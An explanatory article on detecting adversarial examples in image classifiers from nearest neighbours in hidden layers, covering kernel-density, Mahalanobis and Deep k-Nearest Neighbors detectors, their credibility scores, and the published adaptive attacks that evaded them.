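# Detecting adversarial examples from their nearest neighbours in a neural network's hidden layers

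## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and what a detector must do

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a typical case, someone alters a photograph too faintly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had correctly labelled it "whale" now labels it "turtle". Researchers have known since about 2013 that neural networks have this weakness. It matters wherever someone could gain from a wrong answer, as with face recognition or malware filters.

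One response is to train the network until it classifies altered inputs correctly, but this has proved hard. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network was unusually robust for its time, but its accuracy was only 46% against their strongest attacks. Another response leaves the network alone and adds a detector, a separate procedure that examines each input and flags it if something looks wrong. Some detectors compare the activity an input produces inside the network with the activity that familiar examples produce.

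### From pixels to hidden representations

A neural-network classifier processes its input in layers. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, for example, enters as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result and, in most modern networks, replaces negative values with zero. It then passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces is the input's hidden representation at that layer, and can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

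The representation at the penultimate layer is called the embedding. The final layer converts the embedding into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

### A small change with a large effect

An attacker who can change an image freely could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so the problem only makes sense with a limit on the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and a norm measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

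A made-up classifier shows how small a change an attacker may need. Suppose it separates two kinds of 784-pixel image, A and B, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results to get a score, and answers B if the score is positive. A certain image of kind A scores −3, which a logistic output converts to a 5% probability of B. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every other pixel by 0.1 (ignoring pixels already at the end of their range). Each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, and 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. The score is now +0.92 and the probability of B is about 72%. The change has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. If the attacker had picked each pixel's direction at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.14.

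This is a simplified version of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If each of n pixels can change by at most ε and the weights have average size m, the score can change by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays the same. Goodfellow and his colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

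### The attacks that recur

Nearly every attack uses the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a change would raise the network's error. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class; an untargeted attack settles for any. Papers on detection keep returning to the same handful:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, is the trick from the example above applied to a whole network. It takes one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient), which moves every pixel by exactly ε. Some papers write FGM, a label that also covers versions with an L1 or L2 budget.
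- BIM, the basic iterative method, comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result back into the budget after each one. A variant called BIM-a stops as soon as the label flips, and BIM-b runs on for a fixed number of steps, usually well past that point.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes the same small steps and projections, and in the form Mądry and colleagues popularised it starts from random points inside the budget. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with an L∞ budget and no random start. PGD has lasted: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.
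- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, works under L0. It ranks pixels by how much they push the output towards the target class, changes the most effective pair, and repeats.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label flips. For a truly linear classifier a formula gives the answer at once: in the example above, a change of about 0.077 per pixel reaches the boundary.
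- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that works. Its best-known version minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus a penalty that falls as the target class's logit pulls ahead of its strongest rival. The attack confidence κ sets how large a lead the penalty rewards. At κ = 0 the input only just counts as the target class, and at κ = 20 the search keeps pushing until the lead is 20.
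- EAD, the elastic-net attack of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), adds an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels. Without that term it reduces to CW.

Whether an attack stops at the decision boundary or goes well past it matters a good deal for detectors, because they measure where the altered input ends up.

### Why the neighbours should look odd

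A neighbour-based detector needs a reference set of examples whose labels the defender knows, usually the training images. The defender passes each one through the network and stores its representation at a chosen layer. When a new input arrives, the detector computes its representation at the same layer, measures the distance to every stored representation, and finds the k closest, called the input's k nearest neighbours. The method can run at one layer or at all of them.

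When an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it "dog", the pixels barely change, so in the early layers the picture should still lie among cats. At the last layer it must lie on the dog side of the boundary. Somewhere in between it moves from one class's region into the other's, and detectors look for signs of that move. Its neighbours may carry cat labels at one layer and dog labels at the next. It may have crossed the boundary but lie in a sparsely populated region, far from any real dog. Or it may have neighbours from both classes at once. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) expected this mixture to make the surrounding points spread out in more directions than they do around a normal image.

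Some evidence supports this picture. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM and measured how densely training examples of each class surrounded them in the last hidden layer. The density of the true class fell while that of the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed.

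But in the same experiment, the altered digit was moving towards the wrong class's region, and nothing in the geometry forces it to stop before it gets there. Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial inputs lie off the surface on which natural data sit, and they concede that a density score may fail when the input lands very near the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues had raised another problem in 2014. Engineers often use distance between a network's internal features to measure how similar two images look to a person. If two images that look identical can land in different classes, that measure is unreliable in exactly the cases a detector is meant to catch. The attacker controls the input, and the input determines the representation in which the detector searches for neighbours. The question for every detector of this kind is therefore how much more the attacker must change the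 input to place it among neighbours that look normal.

### Scoring a detector, and describing its opponent

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the defender. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

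AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason it makes detectors look better than they are in practice. If the scores of clean and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95% catches only about half the adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. A system that handles many ordinary inputs for every hostile one is rarely usable with a much higher false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore asked researchers to report at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. Many papers on neighbour-based detection report AUC instead.

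The result also depends on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker knows the classifier but doesn't know that a detector is in use, and runs one of the attacks above. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to get past it. A detector must catch oblivious attacks to be useful, but catching them doesn't show that it can catch adaptive ones.

Researchers rarely use these two words. They write "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" instead, and disagree on what the terms mean. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) introduced a detector called NNIF in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, and their "black-box" attacker knows every parameter of the classifier. For Mądry and colleagues, a black-box attacker has no direct access to the network.

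| Source | Term | Has the classifier's parameters | Knows a detector is in use | Has the detector's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | zero-knowledge | yes | no | no |
| Carlini and Wagner | limited-knowledge, or black-box | yes, if the detector is a separate model | yes | no |
| Carlini and Wagner | perfect-knowledge, or white-box | yes | yes | yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | black-box | yes | no | no |
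| Cohen and colleagues | white-box | yes | yes | no |

Carlini and Wagner call an attacker who knows the detection scheme but lacks the trained detector "black-box", while the NNIF paper calls such an attacker "white-box", though its attacker also has the full training set and theirs does not. A claim of white-box robustness therefore means little until one has checked what the attacker is assumed to know and have access to.

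### The kernel-density detector and its defeat

The detector that Feinman and colleagues built in 2017 is the natural starting point, because it is nearly a nearest-neighbour method already. Suppose the network labels an input x as class t. The detector takes the embedding φ(x) and compares it with the embedding of every training example s of class t:

K(x) = sum over s of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

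The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training example's contribution fades with distance. An example at a distance of 3σ adds about 0.0001, compared with 1 for an example at distance zero, so only nearby examples contribute much. A low total means that few real members of class t lie nearby, and the detector flags the input.

Feinman and colleagues paired this density with a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on the same input, switching off a random set of units each time (dropout), and measured how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression, trained on clean, noisy and adversarial examples, combined the two measures. Across FGSM, two versions of BIM, JSMA and CW, the combination reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUC was lower in some cases, such as 72% for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

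Carlini and Wagner examined the density score separately, along with nine other detectors from the same period. On CIFAR-10 they needed only the ordinary CW attack, which produced adversarial images with a higher density than the originals 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues had reported that density fell for 92% of CW examples in their CIFAR-10 test. The two experiments used different networks and different versions of CW (L0 for Feinman and colleagues, L2 for Carlini and Wagner), and neither paper isolates which difference was responsible. In either case, a score that can rise or fall depending on the attack or the network is a poor basis for a detector.

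MNIST was harder, and there they built an adaptive attack. To the usual CW objective they added a second penalty,

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

where m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is positive while the altered image has a lower density than the typical training image, and it vanishes once the image is denser than half of them. The attack ran in two phases: an ordinary CW search for an image that fooled the classifier, then a further search from that image with the new penalty switched on. This evaded the detector, at a price. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice that the digits look tampered with. The attacker needed very little information, however. The search used a random sample of 100 training images to estimate the density, and it worked equally well when the attacker's data were a 5% slice of the training set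 that the defender had never used.

The dropout score took longer to defeat. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to their objective, which gave the search badly scaled values. They rewrote it to fool many fixed random versions of the network at once, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust. When a defender reports that a single adaptive attack failed, the reason may be a flaw in the attack.

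Attackers who knew about the detectors defeated all ten, and several detectors did badly even against attackers unaware of them. A detector that read the network's convolutional layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of CW examples, with a false positive rate of 28%. Another relied on MNIST's border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in natural images and slightly positive in adversarial ones, and it found no difference between the two kinds of image on CIFAR-10. Based on these cases, Carlini and Wagner advised later researchers to test with a strong iterative attack, build an adaptive attack against their own detector, use more data than MNIST, and publish their code. This advice became the standard for judging new detectors, and the local intrinsic dimensionality method of Ma and colleagues was soon tested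 in a similar way.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector, which later papers use as a baseline. At each layer, the detector computes the mean of each class's training representations and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An input's score at that layer is the distance from its representation to the closest class mean, rescaled by the covariance so that differences count for more in directions where the data vary little. A logistic regression then weights and combines the layers' scores. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common image network, the detector caught 95.8% of CW examples at a 5% false positive rate, five times the rate Carlini and Wagner had asked for.

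## Label agreement among neighbours: the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classifier

The kernel-density and Mahalanobis detectors measure how close an input lies to a class. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) instead uses the labels of individual neighbours. Its method, DkNN, finds the training examples nearest to an input at every layer of the network and counts how many have a label other than the predicted one. It works with a normally trained network and needs no adversarial examples for training. DkNN is also a classifier. It replaces the network's prediction with a vote among the neighbours and computes a credibility score, which measures how well the training data support the resulting prediction.

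### From neighbours to a credibility score

DkNN uses the training images as its reference set and searches it at every layer of the network. Papernot and McDaniel used small networks, with four layers for MNIST and SVHN and five for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They also set aside a calibration set of labelled images that the network never trained on, with 750 images for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB.

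DkNN then handles a new input x as follows:

1. It runs x through the network and records the output of every layer.
2. At each layer it looks for the k = 75 training images whose outputs point in the most similar direction (the cosine similarity). Comparing x with every stored output would be slow, because an early layer can produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. DkNN therefore uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts the stored outputs into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket, and searches only the buckets where x lands. The neighbours it finds are approximately the nearest.
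3. For each possible class j, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j). If Ω(λ) is the list of 75 labels found at layer λ, then α(x, j) = sum over λ of the number of labels in Ω(λ) that differ from j.
4. It compares α(x, j) with the calibration scores, which the defender has computed in advance by scoring each calibration image against its true label. The share of calibration scores that are at least as high as α(x, j) is the empirical p-value, p_j(x). A small p-value means that few clean images have neighbours that disagree so much.
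5. It predicts the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is the confidence.

The p-value never rises as the number of disagreeing neighbours grows, so DkNN predicts the class with the most neighbours, counted over all layers. A neighbour at the first layer counts as much as one at the last. Credibility converts the number of neighbours in the predicted class to a scale set by clean images, so it ranks inputs in the same order as that number would, apart from ties.

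### A clean digit and an altered one

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a network has four layers and the classifier finds 75 neighbours in each, or 300 per input. The calibration set has 750 images. The network first receives a clean handwritten 6, then a copy that an attacker has altered so that the network reads it as a 5.

| Layer | Clean 6: neighbours labelled 6 | Altered 6: labelled 6 | Altered 6: labelled 5 | Altered 6: other labels |
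|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 75 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 | 75 | 8 | 65 | 2 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Total | 298 | 103 | 185 | 12 |

For the clean digit, α(x, 6) = 300 − 298 = 2. If 330 of the 750 calibration images score 2 or more, the p-value of "6" is 330/750 = 0.44. Every other class scores at least 298, and no calibration image scores that high, so their p-values are all zero. DkNN therefore predicts 6 with a credibility of 0.44 and a confidence of 1.

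For the altered digit, α(x, 5) = 115 and α(x, 6) = 197. Suppose 15 calibration images score at least 115 and three score at least 197. The p-values are then 0.02 for "5" and 0.004 for "6", so DkNN predicts 5, as the attacker wanted. Its confidence is 0.996 because the next-best label has a p-value of 0.004. Its credibility is only 0.02 because "5" is also a poor fit. This is why Papernot and McDaniel use credibility rather than confidence to detect adversarial inputs.

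Suppose the defender rejects every input with a credibility below 0.1, and the 75th-highest calibration score is 24. Any input with more than 24 disagreeing neighbours out of 300 is then rejected. An attacker who leaves the first layer untouched will fail, since that layer alone supplies 75 disagreeing neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel's case for the method rests on this, because the early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which a small change cannot easily replace. To pass, the attacker must move the input close to training examples of the wrong class almost everywhere in the network.

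An attack that changes only the last layer does even worse, because the other three layers still vote for 6 and DkNN returns the correct label.

### What the calibration guarantees

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that can be applied to any classifier. It assumes no particular distribution for the data, but it requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026, *DANCE*). Images drawn independently from the same source meet this condition.

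The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If 750 calibration images and one new clean image are exchangeable, and all are scored against their true labels, the new image's score is equally likely to take any place among the 751. Its p-value is below 0.1 only if fewer than 75 calibration scores are as high as its own, which puts it among the top 75. The chance of that is 75/751, or just under 10%, and ties can only lower it. Credibility is the largest p-value over all classes, so it is never smaller than the p-value of the true label. A credibility threshold of 0.1 therefore rejects at most about 10% of clean inputs, for any network and dataset. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate for a particular set of 750 images will usually be within about a percentage point of that average.

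The guarantee covers only false alarms. An attacker chooses the input based on the network, so the input is not exchangeable with the calibration images, and the guarantee does not bound the share of attacks that DkNN catches. For example, an adversarial input has a credibility of 1 if all 300 of its neighbours carry the same wrong label.

A threshold of 0.1 also rejects too many clean inputs by the standard Carlini and Wagner proposed, a false positive rate of 1%. Meeting that standard requires a credibility threshold of about 0.01, at which the altered 6 in the invented example would be accepted.

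### The original results

When Papernot and McDaniel replaced the network's answer with the neighbours' vote, accuracy on clean images barely changed. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. They then ran three attacks that targeted the network without taking the neighbours into account, and measured how often each classifier still gave the right label.

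| Dataset | Attack | L∞ budget | Network's accuracy | DkNN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW (L2, κ = 0) | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW (L2, κ = 0) | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
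| GTSRB | CW (L2, κ = 0) | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The gap between BIM and CW is what we would expect from the voting rule. At κ = 0, CW stops once it has fooled the network, so nothing in the attack pushes it to disturb the early layers more than necessary. Papernot and McDaniel found that few neighbours of CW examples carried the network's wrong label, so the true class often won the vote. BIM continues past that point, and they suggest that its adversarial examples take on some real characteristics of the wrong class. A high score against CW at κ = 0 is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

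Against BIM, the vote is wrong more than 80% of the time, so the defence depends on credibility. Papernot and McDaniel grouped the attacked GTSRB images by credibility and plotted the accuracy of each group. Most images had a credibility below 0.5, and those with higher credibility were usually classified correctly. By contrast, the network's softmax probabilities often exceeded 0.9 on FGSM and BIM images that it had misclassified. But a threshold of 0.5 can reject up to half of all clean inputs, and the paper gives only indirect evidence of how well credibility detects attacks, because it reports no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

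Credibility did better than softmax on inputs from outside the training distribution, where a low score is correct. The MNIST classifier's average credibility was 6% on images of letters and 9% on digits rotated by 45 degrees, compared with average softmax probabilities of 33% and 31%. The SVHN classifier's average credibility was 15% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 18% on rotated house numbers, compared with 52% and 33% for softmax. Because the SVHN averages are above 10%, some of those inputs must have cleared a credibility threshold of 0.1.

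The neighbours are also useful for purposes other than detecting attacks, because a person can look at them. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where DkNN disagreed with the official label at high credibility, and several had a wrong or doubtful label. In another test, a standard image network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, many with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players.

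### Feature adversaries and the first adaptive test

Papernot and McDaniel knew that an attacker could aim at the hidden layers directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had shown that a barely visible change can make an image's hidden representation mimic that of an unrelated image. Their attack, now known as a feature adversary, takes a source image x and a guide image g from another class and searches for

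x′ that minimises ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(g)‖, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f_l is the output of layer l. The wrong label comes as a by-product. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds a telling detail: when Sabour and colleagues converted the manipulated representations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the guide images. A detector that searches for neighbours at that layer would find the guide's neighbours.

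Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against an insider who has the training set. For each test image, they chose as a guide the image from another class with the closest first-layer representation, then altered the test image to bring its representation closer to the guide's. The attack used only the first layer. They reasoned that DkNN checks this layer too, and that an input that matches the guide there should also match it in the layers above. The attack changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and 70.0% of SVHN images at ε = 0.1. They judged every successful image they sampled to be either ambiguous or now a digit of the wrong class, and concluded that an attacker often has to change what the image shows.

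The paper's own table gives a reason to doubt this test. The adaptive attack did worse than plain BIM, which ignores the neighbours. BIM defeated the vote on 83% of MNIST images at a smaller budget of 0.25, and on 82% of SVHN images at half the budget. An adaptive attack that does worse than an oblivious one is poorly designed, so its failures are weak evidence for the defence. This one tried to reproduce one guide image's entire first-layer representation, which is stricter than necessary because DkNN uses only the labels of nearby training points, and it did not target the other layers.

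### Giving the attacker a gradient

A better attack has to work on the vote itself, and the vote offers no gradient. A slight change to the input usually leaves its 75 neighbours exactly as they were, so the count stays flat and then jumps. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation. Their attack picks m training examples as guides and minimises

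sum over guides i and layers λ of w_i · σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖ − η_λ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold η_λ is the average distance from a training image to its 75th neighbour at that layer, so it approximates how close an example must be to get a vote. The weight w_i is +1 for a guide from the target class and −1 for one from the true class. For DkNN they simply took 75 guides, all from the target class, with first-layer representations close to the input's.

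A target-class guide that lies 0.5 beyond the threshold adds 0.88 to the sum, one exactly at the threshold adds 0.5, and one that lies 0.5 inside it adds 0.12. The curve is steepest at the threshold, so guides near it influence the search most, and those well inside or far beyond it have little effect. Unlike the feature adversary, the search covers every layer and does not need to reproduce any single image.

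Sitawarin and Wagner gave the attacker access to the network, the training set, k, the distance measure and the calibration set. They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with Papernot and McDaniel's settings, and its accuracy on clean digits was 98.83%. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, the feature adversary reduced accuracy to 88.91%, while the new attack reduced it to 17.44%, and to zero with a budget of 0.3. A version of the attack with no fixed budget, which instead penalizes the L2 size of the change, also reduced accuracy to zero, with an average L2 change of 2.16.

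Plain k-nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels was much more robust to the L∞ attack at 0.2, keeping 85.14% accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner suspect that the budget was too small and that L∞ was the wrong norm for a classifier that compares pixels by Euclidean distance. Even so, the contrast suggests that the weakness lies in the network's representations, where a small change to the pixels can move an input far relative to its neighbours.

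Rejecting inputs with low credibility recovered part of the loss. Most of the successful adversarial digits had a credibility below 0.1, so Sitawarin and Wagner tried that threshold. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 7.7 points to 91.15%, in line with the ceiling of about 10% that the calibration sets. At an L∞ budget of 0.2, 28% of the successful attacks still passed, so the attacker got a wrong answer accepted for about 23 digits in every 100. At 0.3, 43% passed, which also came to about 43 digits in every 100. The attack was designed to cause misclassification with a small change, not to raise credibility, and Sitawarin and Wagner expected that simple tuning would push credibility higher.

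They expected thresholds to look worse on SVHN and GTSRB, where more clean images have low credibility. Because of the calibration, though, a threshold of 0.1 can't reject much more than 10% of clean images on any dataset. Clean images in harder datasets have more disagreeing neighbours, so the same threshold tolerates more disagreement and is easier for an attacker to evade.

Two of their caveats favour DkNN. First, some of the L2 examples had changed the digit itself. A few 4s had closed tops and could pass for 9s, and one 6 had lost part of the stroke that distinguishes it from a 5. A classifier that changes its answer on such an image has hardly made a mistake. The L∞ examples usually made slight changes across the whole image and left the digit as readable as before. Second, although credibility missed some adversarial examples, it was still a more robust warning sign than the softmax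 score of an ordinary network.

*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacks DkNN by approximating its vote with a small network. This network, a single fully connected layer, takes a hidden representation and predicts what share of its neighbours would carry each label. It is differentiable, so FGSM and BIM can use its gradients. Training it to match the full distribution of labels worked better in most tests than matching only the winning label, as one would expect when the attack's target adds up counts. Compared with plain BIM, BIM run through this network lowered DkNN's accuracy from 16.8% to 5.97% on MNIST, from 17.9% to 10.23% on SVHN, and from 16.28% to 12.88% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Li and colleagues also tried rejecting inputs with a credibility below 0.5. In one test, this caught 71.42% of the adversarial examples but also rejected 47.54% of the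 clean ones, close to the half that this threshold allows.

### How far the attacker must go to look credible

An attack on DkNN must cause a wrong answer and also give it high credibility, because a wrong answer with low credibility can still be caught. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020), the same two researchers measured how much the input must change to achieve each goal. They first improved their attack. The old version fixed its guides and thresholds at the start, and these became less relevant as the input moved, so the new version recomputed them every few steps. Half the guides now came from the true class, and the attack pushed the input away from them. It also started several of its searches from real images of the wrong class, to avoid getting stuck, and replaced the S-curve with a simpler function.

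The results below give the average L2 change needed to fool each classifier on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner tested each neighbour-based defence on the first 100 test digits it classified correctly.

| Classifier | Attack | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | CW | 1.40 |
| DkNN | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019 | 1.99 |
| DkNN | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 1.75 |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 2.46 |
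| Adversarially trained network, no neighbours | CW | 2.83 |
| DkNN, with credibility of at least 0.275 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 3.39 |
| DkNN, with credibility of 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020 | 4.03 |

Without the credibility check, an attacker must change an image about a quarter more to fool DkNN than to fool the ordinary network. Adversarial training (training the network on attacked images) doubles the change needed. The comparison isn't perfect, since the study used CW to attack the plain networks and the new method to attack the neighbour-based ones, but adversarial training beat every neighbour defence in the study.

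To reach a credibility of 0.275, the attacker needs about 98% of the neighbours, or roughly 294 of 300, to carry the wrong label, and the average change nearly doubles to 3.39. For a credibility of 1, all 300 must carry the wrong label, and the average change rises to 4.03. Sitawarin and Wagner say changes of this size are clearly visible and carry some of the wrong digit's meaning. They conclude that credibility may be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, but warn that a better attack could overturn this.

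Other measurements suggest that attacks need changes of a similar size. In the 2019 experiments, an L2 attack with an average change of 3.38 reached an average credibility of 0.38. Li and colleagues reported an average credibility of 0.46 at a change of about 3.0, so a better attack may already have slightly reduced the change needed. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack on the kernel-density detector needed an average change of 3.81 on the same dataset.

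The L2 size of a change doesn't by itself determine whether a person would notice it, though. The successful L∞ attacks at a budget of 0.2 had an average L2 size of 3.48, larger than the change needed to reach a credibility of 0.275, yet they usually didn't change which digit a person would see. The L2 attacks concentrate their change on the strokes that matter, where a person looks, but an attacker can spread an equally large change over the background without redrawing the digit. At a budget of 0.2, this let 28% of successful attacks pass a credibility threshold of 0.1. The favourable result for credibility therefore holds for one kind of attack on one easy dataset.

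### Neighbours at a single layer

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner also tried to build a defence from the same parts, but they kept the neighbour vote at only one layer and dropped the credibility score. They tested whether the right representation could make the vote itself hard to fool. On MNIST, replacing an ordinary network's last layer with a vote among 75 neighbours raised the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier from 1.47 to 2.11. The best representation came from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input without labels. It raised the average to 3.07, though clean accuracy fell to 95.1%.

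On CIFAR-10, the neighbour vote made an ordinary ResNet easier to fool, lowering the change needed from 0.21 to 0.14. On an adversarially trained ResNet, it raised the change needed from 1.24 to 2.30, while clean accuracy fell by one point to 79.5%. This gain seems to depend mostly on the adversarial training, which had already made the representation stable.

Some of these numbers also depended on the attack. One adversarially trained MNIST model looked very robust until Sitawarin and Wagner ran a slow attack that uses only the predicted labels, not gradients. It found changes averaging about 2.0, much smaller than those the gradient attack had found, so the model had looked robust largely because the gradient search had failed. They then used their 2020 attack to retest a single-layer vote on MNIST, with k = 5. On ordinary features, the change needed to fool it fell from 2.10 under the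 old attack to 1.52, only slightly more than the 1.40 needed for a network with no defence.

The same paper contains the only guarantee for this family that holds against every change up to a given size. It uses a single neighbour and a network whose representation never moves farther than the input does (a Lipschitz constant of 1). Let m be the distance from the input's representation to the nearest wrong-class example, minus the distance to the nearest right-class example. A change of L2 size d can bring the wrong example closer by at most d and push the right one away by at most d, so the label can't change unless d is at least m/2. Using the first layer of such a network, Sitawarin and Wagner certified 80% of MNIST test digits against any change of up to 0.5, and 36% against any change of up to 1, with 97.0% clean accuracy. But a single-neighbour rule on the raw pixels certified slightly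 more, 81% and 41%, at 96.8% accuracy. The learned representation gave almost no benefit, and the deeper layers did worse, because distances shrink as the input passes through the network.

### Tests on larger models

The experiments that introduced and attacked DkNN used networks of four or five layers and mostly images of digits. There is little evidence from the much larger models now in use, and it covers the parts of the method separately.

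The calibration holds up on clean data. Feng and colleagues ran a one-layer version of the DkNN score, with k = 75, on image representations from CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. For each image, they collected the set of labels that the conformal test could not rule out at a 10% error rate. Averaged over 11 datasets, these sets contained the true label 93.6% of the time, above the 90% target. However, the sets averaged 4.26 labels, compared with 2.21 for the method with the smallest sets. The experiment did not include attacks.

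Engineers have also applied DkNN in other fields with only light testing. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) uses DkNN's credibility score at a radio base station, where a classifier picks the direction to send a signal. The adversarial inputs come from FGSM, the single-step attack, so the tests don't show how well the system would hold up against an attacker who knows it uses nearest neighbours.

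Work on anomaly detection comes closer to the adaptive case. These systems learn from a few normal images and flag parts of a new image that lie far from all of them. Many now take their representations from DINOv2, a large vision model. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacks them by training a small network to predict the distance to the nearest neighbours, then following that network's gradient. Li and colleagues used the same method with labels instead of distances. The attack worked well enough that the 2025 paper also proposes a defence. On CIFAR-10, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found no detector based on feature distance that could resist an attacker who knew which detector was in use. Neither experiment used label agreement across layers, so the full DkNN, with its vote and its credibility threshold, still seems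 to lack an adaptive test on a model of this size.

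## Neighbour label counts as a statistical test at each layer

DkNN adds up the disagreeing neighbours from every layer and compares the total with the totals of clean images from all classes. Clean images typically have more disagreeing neighbours in early layers than in late ones, so a few near the output may be very unusual but barely change the total. Pooling the classes can also hide unusual totals, because some classes are more easily confused with others, and a total that is normal for a dog may be unusual for a ship.

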